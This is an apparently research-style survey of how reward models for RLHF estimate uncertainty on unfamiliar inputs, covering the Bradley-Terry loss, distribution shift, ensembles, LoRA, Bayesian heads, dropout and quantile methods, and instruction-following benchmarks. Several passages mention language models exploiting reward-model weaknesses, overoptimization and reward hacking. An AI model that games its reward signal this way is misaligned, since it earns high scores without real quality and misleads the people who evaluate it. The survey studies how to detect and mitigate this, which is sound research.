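# Reward-model uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs and its effect on instruction following

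## Reward models, preference data and distribution shift

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers train it on human or AI judgements of which of two answers is better. They then use its scores to pick good answers, or to train the language model to write more of them. Developers used the second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train OpenAI's InstructGPT and many later chat assistants.

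A reward model learns to estimate scores from a limited set of comparisons, and developers then apply it to answers that may look nothing like the ones in that set. Some reward models therefore also output how uncertain each score is. One question is whether these uncertainty estimates stay calibrated on inputs unlike the training data, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are still right 80% of the time. Another is whether gains on instruction-following benchmarks reflect a general improvement when developers use the estimates to choose among answers or to train a model.

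### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two answers and a label marking the preferred answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on answers from many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been the name, the caveat or the extra length. Labels are also not ground truth, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

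Most reward models turn such comparisons into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the probability that A is preferred to B is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5.

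Training minimises the average, over all pairs in the data, of this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss on the pair above is 0.37 if the labeller preferred A and 1.17 if the labeller preferred B. Each training step widens the gap between the two rewards in the first case and narrows it in the second. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome (0.31 in the first case, 0.69 in the second), so pairs that it already ranks correctly with near certainty change it very little.

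Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. This makes it difficult to attach an uncertainty to a single score. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that two reward models can give an answer quite different scores and still agree about every preference.

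A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) added a linear layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass through the preference data because longer training gave no better results. Preference datasets vary widely in size. Xu and colleagues used one with 7,118 pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, used training sets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and some of its starting models had already been trained on about 26 million. Even that many pairs cover only a small part of what users might ask and how models might reply.

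### Two uses of a reward model

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model independently samples n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change, so every returned answer is one it could have written anyway. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the divergence between the answers that best-of-n returns and those the model ordinarily writes. With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.2 for n = 512, and it continues to rise slowly without limit as n increases.

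The other use is as the training signal in reinforcement learning. Here the language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly maximise

expected reward − τ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and τ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues warn, the language model may drift a long way and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of getting better.

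Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both take the reward model away from its training data, but in different ways. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trace the problem in reinforcement learning to developers collecting preference data only once, in advance. Each update changes the model that generates the answers, so after enough updates the reward model is scoring answers from a model that contributed nothing to the preference data. In best-of-n sampling, the generating model stays the same, but the system returns only the highest-scoring answer, which is seldom typical when it is chosen from hundreds.

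Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning require different things from a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can provide a worse training signal for reinforcement learning than a less accurate model.

### Three kinds of shift

"Out-of-distribution" means drawn from a different source than the training data. For a reward model, this can happen in three ways that are easy to confuse.

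Distribution shift can come from new prompts. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same labellers had judged both sets of summaries, so the shift came from the texts being summarised.

Distribution shift can occur when the prompts stay the same but the answers come from a different source. To create this shift, Lin and colleagues kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and generated new answers with Llama-3-8B models. Developers create the same shift whenever they use an existing reward model to score a newer language model's answers.

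A small experiment suggests that a reward model loses more accuracy on unfamiliar answers than on unfamiliar prompts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) machine-translated the test data for an English summarization reward model into French, Spanish and German. The model picked the preferred summary 72.3% of the time on the English originals, 70.3% when only the prompts were translated, and 65.7% when only the answers were. The experiment covered one small reward model on one task, and a German summary of an English text is an unusual kind of unfamiliar answer, so the exact sizes of these drops deserve little weight.

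The last source of shift is selection, which can occur even when the prompts and the language model stay the same. Suppose a language model produces an odd kind of answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model wrongly scores that kind above everything else. Ordinary sampling returns it on 0.1% of prompts, while best-of-n returns it on 1.6% of prompts at n = 16 and on about 40% at n = 512. A reward model can therefore be accurate on nearly everything the language model writes and still fail on much of what the system returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes how best-of-n picks less typical answers as n grows, with high scores that come from spurious features rather than quality. This is one source of overoptimization, in which pushing the score higher stops improving true quality or lowers it. Reinforcement learning combines selection with a change in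 the language model, since it keeps rewarding the highest-scoring answers as the model is updated.

### Held-out data and out-of-distribution data

Developers usually create held-out data, which they do not use in training, by splitting one dataset at random, so both parts share the same prompt source, answer-writing models and labellers. Good results on the held-out part show that the reward model has learned more than its own training pairs, but they are weak evidence of how it will do on other kinds of data. Lin and colleagues therefore count their held-out validation sets as in-distribution.

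Xu and colleagues trained a reward model with an uncertainty estimate on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference and held out 352 more. They treated two public test sets for reward models as out-of-distribution: RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RM-Bench, whose makers wrote the answers so that style would mislead. The model was right on 79% of the held-out pairs, 87% of RewardBench and 68% of RM-Bench, so an out-of-distribution test can evidently be easier than the held-out one. Accuracy depends on how hard the pairs are as well as how unfamiliar they are, so a high score on a new dataset does not prove that a reward model handles distribution shift in general.

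Another limit of fixed test sets such as RewardBench and RM-Bench is that they use the same answer pairs for every reward model. They test a reward model on new prompts and answers, but not on answers selected because that model scored them highest among hundreds.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and more data would reduce it. For example, if a reward model trained only on summaries of Reddit posts has to score two proofs in topology, its training barely constrains the scores. Adding a few thousand labelled proofs to its training data would constrain them more.

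Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement or noise in the judgements, and more data would not remove it. Suppose two models are asked how long to boil an egg. One replies with a number of minutes, and the other adds a paragraph on why the yolk sets. Some people prefer the first reply and some prefer the second, and more labels would only measure that split more exactly. Such disagreement is common. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives a rate of 25% in real preference annotation.

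A single probability cannot tell the two apart. Imagine many reward models that fit the training data equally well. If all of them put a pair at 0.5, they agree that people are evenly divided, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half of them say 0.05 and half say 0.95, the average is again 0.5, but now the models disagree about something that further labels could settle. *RewardUQ* sets out the standard way to separate the parts:

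total variance = variance of the models' predictions + average variance of the label under each model.

The left-hand term of the sum is the epistemic uncertainty and the right-hand term is the aleatoric uncertainty. The total is 0.25 in both cases. When the models agree, all of it is aleatoric. When they disagree, 0.2025 is epistemic and 0.0475 is aleatoric.

Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, rewards are fixed numbers and all the noise is in the labels. A reward difference of 0.8 gives a preference probability of 0.69, which already allows for 31 people in 100 choosing the other response. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the reward difference itself. If the training data leave that difference anywhere between −0.2 and 1.8, the probability could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.86. Xu and colleagues send uncertain pairs to a stronger model, and they use only epistemic uncertainty to select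 them, reasoning that a better judge can do little about a question on which people simply differ.

### Instruction following and its benchmarks

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a prompt asks, in content and in form. Researchers measure it with two types of benchmark, which differ in who grades the responses.

One family of benchmarks uses open-ended tasks and an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into a public demonstration of an early chatbot. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. A model that matched the baseline would get 50%. Because the judge tends to favour long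 answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a corrected score. The correction uses a regression that explains the judge's verdicts by the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected its 500 prompts, many of them technical, from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with that of a baseline such as GPT-4 on a five-point scale, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies reward models, turns the judgements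 into a ranking.

MT-Bench is smaller and tests conversation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A judge can compare two models' answers or score a single answer, and published results usually report the average score out of ten.

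IFEval belongs to the other family, in which a program marks the answers. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) listed 25 types of instruction that simple code can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a reply entirely in lowercase or a ban on commas. Each of the benchmark's 541 prompts contains at least one such instruction. IFEval reports the share of individual instructions that a model followed and the share of prompts on which it followed all of them, each in a strict and a loose version. The loose version also passes an answer that meets the instruction once bold or italic marks, the first line or the last line are removed, so an opening "Sure, here it is:" does not fail an otherwise correct reply. It can also pass an answer that was too long, because removing a line can bring it within the limit.

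Code grades constraints of this kind more reliably. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) compared rule-based checks with GPT-4o as a judge on an extension of IFEval, and found that the judge's inflated scores hid part of the decline in performance as the number of instructions grew. But the code checks only the constraints, not whether the answer is correct. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and any short reply passes, even if it names the wrong person. IFEval is still in use. *SEIF* (2026) reports it alongside newer tests such as AgentIF, which combines code with LLM judges for grading and whose instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints.

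### Why calibration and benchmark gains can come apart

A reward model can be well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match outcomes over many predictions, yet do badly at choosing an answer, which depends on comparing a handful of scores on one prompt. It can also choose well despite poor calibration.

A reward model that gives every pair a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated on a test set that contains each pair in both orders, but it is useless for choosing between answers. Well-calibrated uncertainty estimates can also fail to affect the choice when they are used in a pessimistic score, which is the reward estimate minus a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. The penalty can change the choice only if the reward estimates for some candidates are more uncertain than for others. If a strange prompt makes them all equally uncertain, the penalty lowers every score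 by the same amount and the same answer still has the highest score.

A method can also do well on a benchmark when its uncertainty estimates are the wrong size. Yu and colleagues define the pessimistic score as the reward minus λ times the uncertainty, where the developer sets the weight λ. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves the system's answers, and therefore its benchmark results, unchanged. A good result therefore shows only that the ordering of the uncertainties was of some use on those prompts.

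Even a solid gain on LLM-judged benchmarks may not carry over to instruction-following tests, because the uncertainty penalty might only steer the system towards a style the judges like. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found a similar gap when it tested methods for selecting training data. The methods raised results on knowledge and answer-quality benchmarks but brought no matching gain on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

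Evidence on one question therefore doesn't answer the other, and studies tend to address one at a time. *RewardUQ* measures accuracy and calibration but leaves out language-model training to evaluate the uncertainty estimates on their own. Xu and colleagues used their estimates to train language models, which they evaluated on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, all of which rely on an LLM judge.

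## How a reward model is given an uncertainty estimate

To score an answer, a reward model converts the prompt and answer into an embedding z, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. A small final layer, the head, converts z into the reward r. Methods for estimating uncertainty repeat, randomise or extend either the head or the part of the model that produces z, which gives an uncertainty estimate u. *RewardUQ* uses an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where the developer chooses the multiplier β. Conformal methods instead set the interval's width from errors on held-out data.

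### Ensembles of whole reward models

The most common method is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) starts each model from the same pretrained language model, adds a new, randomly initialised final layer, and trains all the parameters. To make the models differ more, it assigns each preference pair a random weight of 0 or 2 for each model and keeps that weight throughout training, so each model learns from about half of the pairs.

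At test time all K members score the answer. The mean of their scores serves as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

r = (1/K) Σ r_k

u = √( Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) )

Scores of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 give r = 1.2 and u = 0.3.

This u measures epistemic uncertainty. Where preference pairs are plentiful, training moves the members towards the same reward differences. Elsewhere, the members still differ because of their random starting weights and different samples of the data, so u should grow with distance from the training data. Disagreement among people does not raise u in the same way, because members trained on evenly split labels all predict a reward difference near zero.

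But the members of an ensemble can make the same errors, since they usually share a pretrained model and a source of preference data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the shared pretraining matters. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. On held-out Reddit summaries, the accuracy of the 25 reward models had a standard deviation below one percentage point at every model size. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run also scored each other's top choices higher than models from other runs did. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed therefore tends to understate the uncertainty. Some errors are common to all members. In one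 example, every member gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the user.

Full ensembles take a lot of memory and compute. A reward model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so an ensemble of five takes 80 gigabytes, all of which must stay in memory alongside the language model being trained during reinforcement learning. Pretraining each reward model separately requires far more resources still.

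### Small heads on shared features

An ensemble takes less compute when its members are separate heads on one language model. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on a shared model, fine-tuned the model as well as the heads, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. One pass through the data was enough, whereas they trained each member of a full ensemble for three passes. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained only the heads. Its ten heads have 20,480 weights in total, and a single run of the network produces all ten rewards.

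Whether such heads disagree on the right inputs depends on how they are trained. Suppose the embeddings are fixed and every head is linear. The Bradley-Terry loss then changes a head's weights only along directions in which the embeddings of preferred and rejected answers differ. Along those directions, heads trained on the same pairs end up with nearly the same weights because the loss is convex. In every other direction, each head keeps its random starting weights, so the heads disagree about answers whose embeddings lie in those directions, as an epistemic uncertainty estimate requires.

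Ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, would erase that disagreement. *RewardUQ* therefore penalises each head's distance from its own random starting weights. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data where a reward model is uncertain, adds a term to its loss for the same reason. The size of the disagreement in directions without data depends on how large the developer made the starting weights, so there is no reason to expect it to be calibrated without further adjustment.

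Shared features also limit what the heads can disagree about. If the language model gives a strange answer the same embedding as a good one, every head will score it as good.

### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ throughout the network while adding a moderate number of parameters. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, training only A and B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, W has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% of that. The ensemble stores one base model and K small adapters, and computes the mean and standard deviation as before.

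Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that plain LoRA members tend to be too similar. They attribute this to each adapter learning only a small update to a shared model. B also starts at zero, so every member begins with the same language model. To make the members more diverse, they stack the members' A matrices and reward a high ratio of nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The ratio is 1 if two members both have A = (1, 0), and 1.41 if one has (1, 0) and the other (0, 1).

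Zhai and colleagues apply the preference loss to the ensemble's average reward rather than to each member's reward, so the loss doesn't push members to agree even on the training pairs. The standard deviation of their rewards can therefore be large on familiar data too.

LoRA ensembles save memory but not much computation, because every adapter must still run on every answer during reinforcement learning (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*).

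### Ensemble members that differ in score but agree on every comparison

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between rewards, so adding a function of the prompt alone, C(x), to the rewards doesn't change the preference probabilities. The data therefore cannot determine C(x), which statisticians call an identifiability problem. Each member of an ensemble can learn a different C(x), and the standard deviation used to estimate uncertainty then includes those differences.

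Take two members and two answers to one prompt:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Difference | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Member 2 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Standard deviation | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |

The members agree completely on the comparison, but each answer gets an uncertainty of 2.83. *RewardUQ* bounds the preference probability by comparing the top of one answer's interval with the bottom of the other's. With β = 1, the bounds are 0.008 and 0.998.

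A pessimistic score would still choose A in this example, but the offset can do harm when the members also have some real disagreement. Suppose member 2 gives B a score of 3.9 instead of 4.4. The standard deviation is still 2.83 for A but falls to 2.47 for B, so B looks more certain. Subtracting 8 from both of member 2's scores changes no preference, but it raises the standard deviation for B to 3.18 while A stays at 2.83, so B now looks less certain. The arbitrary offset therefore determines which answer gets the larger penalty. Taking the lowest score is no safer, because the member with the lowest offset may supply it every time.

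Reward models in real ensembles differ by more than offsets. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) scored preferred answers with ten reward models and found a median variance above 3.81 on every dataset. Offsets alone could produce that variance, but then the variance of the reward differences between answers would be zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* measured the variance of these differences across its ten heads on four parts of RewardBench and found it was substantial.

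One remedy is to centre the rewards during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty, η(r(preferred) + r(rejected))², to the loss for each pair. In the table, this would move both members towards 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B, removing the false uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* and *RewardUQ* use the same penalty, which *RewardUQ* calls crucial and often overlooked. The penalty acts only on training pairs, so the members' offsets can differ again on an unfamiliar prompt, which raises the uncertainty of all the answers together.

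Centring can also discard information when a developer compares answers to different prompts, for example to select training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on six finished reward models by subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but the average human rating of the top-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The subtracted averages had evidently carried some information about which prompts had good answers, even in the three models trained on preference pairs.

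Another remedy is to estimate uncertainty for the pair of answers directly. The simplest way is to take the difference between each member's two scores and then the standard deviation of those differences, which gives the correct value of zero in the table. A preference model instead takes both answers as input and outputs the probability that one is better, so it has no single-answer scores that could drift. Xu and colleagues get their uncertainty estimate from a Gaussian-process preference model. The drawback of preference models is that they need many comparisons. Comparing 16 answers with each other takes 120.

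Preference models can also represent patterns that no single score can, such as people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the training data contain. A reward model can then be wrong about answers from a new source, even with unlimited training data. Ensemble members that all assume the Bradley-Terry model can agree on the wrong reward, so their disagreement may not reveal the error.

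Reward models trained on absolute ratings, such as 3 out of 4 for helpfulness, do not have this problem, because an offset would make the predicted ratings wrong.

### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head replaces the ensemble with a formula. The reward is r = θ'z, where θ is the head's list of weights and θ'z is the sum of the products of matching entries. Before seeing data, the method assumes that each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. Training finds the most probable weights, and a Laplace approximation treats the remaining uncertainty about them as a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹, where

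H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)'.

The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, and I is the identity matrix. The weight w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability, so it is at most 0.25. *RewardUQ* omits w, which makes H easier to update as new pairs arrive. The uncertainty of an answer's reward is

u = √(z'H⁻¹z).

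Consider embeddings with only two entries. Suppose there are 99 training pairs, the two answers in each pair differ by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second, λ = 1, and w is omitted. Then H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and H⁻¹ has 0.01 and 1. The uncertainty is √0.01 = 0.1 for an answer along the familiar direction, z = (1, 0), and √1 = 1 for an answer along the unfamiliar direction, z = (0, 1). With w = 0.25 for every pair, the familiar uncertainty would be about 0.2 and the unfamiliar one would still be 1. Omitting w therefore makes the head look at least twice as certain as it should along well-covered directions.

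This is epistemic uncertainty, and more pairs that differ in the second entry would reduce it. For a fixed direction of z, u also grows in proportion to the length of z.

The 99 pairs could be uninformative about the second entry for two reasons. Either no training answer had that feature, or every training answer had it because it describes the prompt's topic, so it cancelled in every comparison. In the second case, a typical pair has embeddings (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the formula assigns both ordinary training answers an uncertainty of about 1, which is the offset problem again. Replacing z with the difference zA − zB in the formula gives 0.1, the correct uncertainty for the comparison.

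Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula, b√(z'M⁻¹z), but build M by summing zz' over all the individual training answers instead of over differences. The constant b depends on the data and on how often the bound may fail. With b = 1, both ordinary training answers get an uncertainty of about 0.1, while a feature that no training answer had still gets 1. With this M, the formula measures how unfamiliar an answer is, which suits a warning signal, but not how well the comparisons determine the answer's reward. Yu and colleagues' caution penalty, which relies on prediction error, also measures unfamiliarity.

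Zhang and colleagues derive their formula as a bound on the error of the reward, up to an added constant, assuming the network is infinitely wide. They argue for using only the last layer because pretraining gives a language model features that transfer well to new text, while the head depends entirely on the preference data. If the features do not transfer well to some input, the formula does not detect this. For example, repetitive nonsense with the same embedding as a well-organised answer would get a low uncertainty.

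The method takes very little compute. A developer can add it to a finished reward model by running the training pairs through the network once and inverting one matrix. After that, each answer needs about d² multiplications, where d is the length of the embedding. For d = 4,096, that is about 17 million, compared with billions for each word the language model processes.

### The Laplace approximation on LoRA weights

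In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) extend the same idea from the head to the LoRA weights throughout the network. They train a reward model with LoRA in the ordinary way, then compute a matrix of curvatures, which describes how sharply the fit to the preference data worsens as the LoRA weights move away from their trained values. The less the fit worsens in a given direction, the more uncertain the weights are in that direction. Inverting the matrix gives a covariance Σ for the weights.

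At test time the method computes g, the gradient of the answer's reward with respect to the LoRA weights, which tells how much a small change in each weight would move the reward. The variance of the reward is

Λ = g'Σg.

For a linear head, the gradient of θ'z is z, so the formula reduces to the Bayesian head's formula. Yang and colleagues then subtract either k√Λ or kΛ from the reward, where the developer sets k.

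The uncertainty is epistemic, and it should grow when an answer's reward depends on weights that the preference data constrained only weakly. Unlike a Bayesian head, the method can capture uncertainty about some of the features as well as about how to weigh them. But the estimate covers only weights near one trained solution, and treats the network as linear there. It leaves out very different weights that fit the data equally well, such as those another ensemble member might find.

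Yang and colleagues also combine the method with ensembles by averaging the members' rewards and treating their errors as independent. If five members each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.2. This figure is probably too small, because members that learn from the same pairs are unlikely to make independent errors. It also leaves out how much the members' rewards differ.

The approximation needs no retraining, but its curvature matrix is much larger than one for the head alone. Scoring each answer requires a gradient as well as a forward pass.

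### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time. The system scores the same answer K times with different random selections and takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores, as if each selection were an ensemble member.

*RewardUQ* tests a version for language models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Such a model implies a reward,

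r = τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to answer y, and τ is the penalty weight from the reinforcement-learning objective. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers. Dropout acts just before the final layer, so the K repetitions can share the rest of the computation. Only one model needs training, but scoring also requires the starting model.

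Developers use the method to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but its link to the training data is weak. For an ordinary linear head with dropout probability p, the variance of the reward is

p/(1 − p) × Σ (θ_i z_i)².

This formula has no term for the number of training examples. In the two-dimensional example above, the data don't constrain the second weight, so the prior leaves it at zero. Suppose the first weight is 1 and p = 0.1. The familiar answer (1, 0) then gets an uncertainty of 0.33 and the unfamiliar answer (0, 1) gets zero, whereas the Bayesian head gives the unfamiliar answer the higher uncertainty. Dropout deeper in a network is more complicated, but the spread still depends on the trained weights and the input, and nothing built into the method makes it grow where data are scarce.

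### Heads that predict a mean and a variance

A reward model can also predict its own spread. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, use a head with two outputs, a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s, for each of several rated qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. They train on human ratings of single answers. With maximum likelihood, the loss for a rating R is, up to a constant,

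log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²).

If half of the ratings for a certain kind of answer are 2 and half are 4, the loss is lowest at μ = 3 and s = 1. More ratings would not reduce s, so this is aleatoric uncertainty. One run of the network produces both μ and s, so this method takes almost no more compute than an ordinary reward model.

Lou and colleagues also tried a loss that draws a random reward from the predicted distribution and takes its squared distance from the rating. If the distribution has mean μ and standard deviation s, and the rating is R, this loss averages (μ − R)² + s². That always falls as s shrinks, so the loss pushes s toward zero whatever the spread of the ratings. This version still scored higher on RewardBench, 92.9 against 91.7 for maximum likelihood on the same base model. But RewardBench tests which answer gets the higher reward, so the score is not evidence that the predicted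 variance is meaningful.

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a similar head on preference pairs. They treat both rewards as normally distributed and calculate the preference probability by averaging the sigmoid over the possible differences between them. A larger variance brings this probability closer to 0.5. For a mean difference of 2, the probability is 0.88 with no variance and 0.72 if the difference has a standard deviation of 3. When the labeller agrees with the model, the extra variance raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.33. When the labeller disagrees, it lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.27. Training should therefore shrink the variance on pairs that the model orders correctly and increase it on pairs that it gets wrong.

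However, preference pairs determine this variance poorly. A fixed difference of 0.93 also gives a probability of 0.72, so the labels on such a pair are consistent with both a small, certain difference and a large, uncertain one. The code that Sun and colleagues print also differs from their derivation, because it averages −log σ over random draws instead of taking −log of the average probability. Since −log σ is convex, that average rises with the variance whichever answer the labeller preferred, so the printed code pushes the variance down on every training pair.

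Even a variance that correctly describes noise in the training labels may not rise on unfamiliar inputs, because nothing in the loss favors a large variance where there are no ratings. For example, if raters agreed about arithmetic and disagreed about jokes, the head learns to predict a small variance for text that resembles arithmetic. A topology proof may also resemble arithmetic, and would then get a small variance even though the reward model has no basis for judging the proof.

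Sun and colleagues report higher uncertainty on unfamiliar data, with values of 0.046 to 0.065 on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets, compared with 0.031 on familiar chat. They calculate this figure as the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of many other answers, so it depends on the means as well as the predicted variances. If every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, two with equal means have an overlap of 1, and two whose means are 6 apart have an overlap of 0.01. An answer with a reward far above the others therefore counts as nearly certain, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant to prevent overoptimization.

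In another test they reversed a growing share of the training labels. The measure rose until half of the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one, which is how a measure of label noise should behave.

### Quantile regression

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it describes ratings poorly when some people love an answer and others hate it. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts a set of quantiles instead. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The loss for this quantile adds 0.9 for each point a rating is above the prediction and 0.1 for each point it is below.

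The method keeps the language model frozen and trains one linear layer for each combination of quantile and quality. A separate small network, trained on preference pairs, uses the prompt to set the weight of each quality. The weighted sum of the quantiles describes the final reward, and their average is the score. This requires only one run of the language model. The first stage requires absolute ratings and also fixes the offset.

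Dorka describes the uncertainty as aleatoric, and the way the layers extrapolate gives no reason to expect it to capture epistemic uncertainty too. The 0.9 quantile minus the 0.1 quantile is a linear function of the embedding, so on an unfamiliar embedding the difference can be large, small or even negative.

Adding quantiles also hides conflict between qualities. If an answer always gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the two have equal weight, every quantile of the final reward is 2. The reward looks completely certain, although the answer is both very helpful and very harmful.

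### Adding epistemic uncertainty to a predicted spread

Lou and colleagues address the gap by training three of their mean-and-variance models with different random seeds. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the largest difference between any two models' rewards, so rewards of 2.1, 2.9 and 3.3 give an uncertainty of 1.2. Because the models learn from ratings, this difference is not an arbitrary offset. Their alternative measure is the largest variance that any of the models predicts, which is meant to cover both kinds of uncertainty. It fails if all three models predict a small variance for an unfamiliar answer.

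Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, represent both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one model. The model describes each answer by a list of non-negative factors and multiplies them by a list of weights common to all answers. Both lists are random. The spread of an answer's factors represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the common weights represents epistemic uncertainty. Training adjusts these distributions together with the language model and takes roughly as much compute as training one reward model.

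Epistemic uncertainty is larger for answers that rely on factors with uncertain weights. An answer with a quality that matches none of the factors may activate them only weakly, leaving its reward and uncertainty both close to zero. Rewards in this model cannot be negative, so such an answer at least scores near the bottom of the scale.

### Generative reward models

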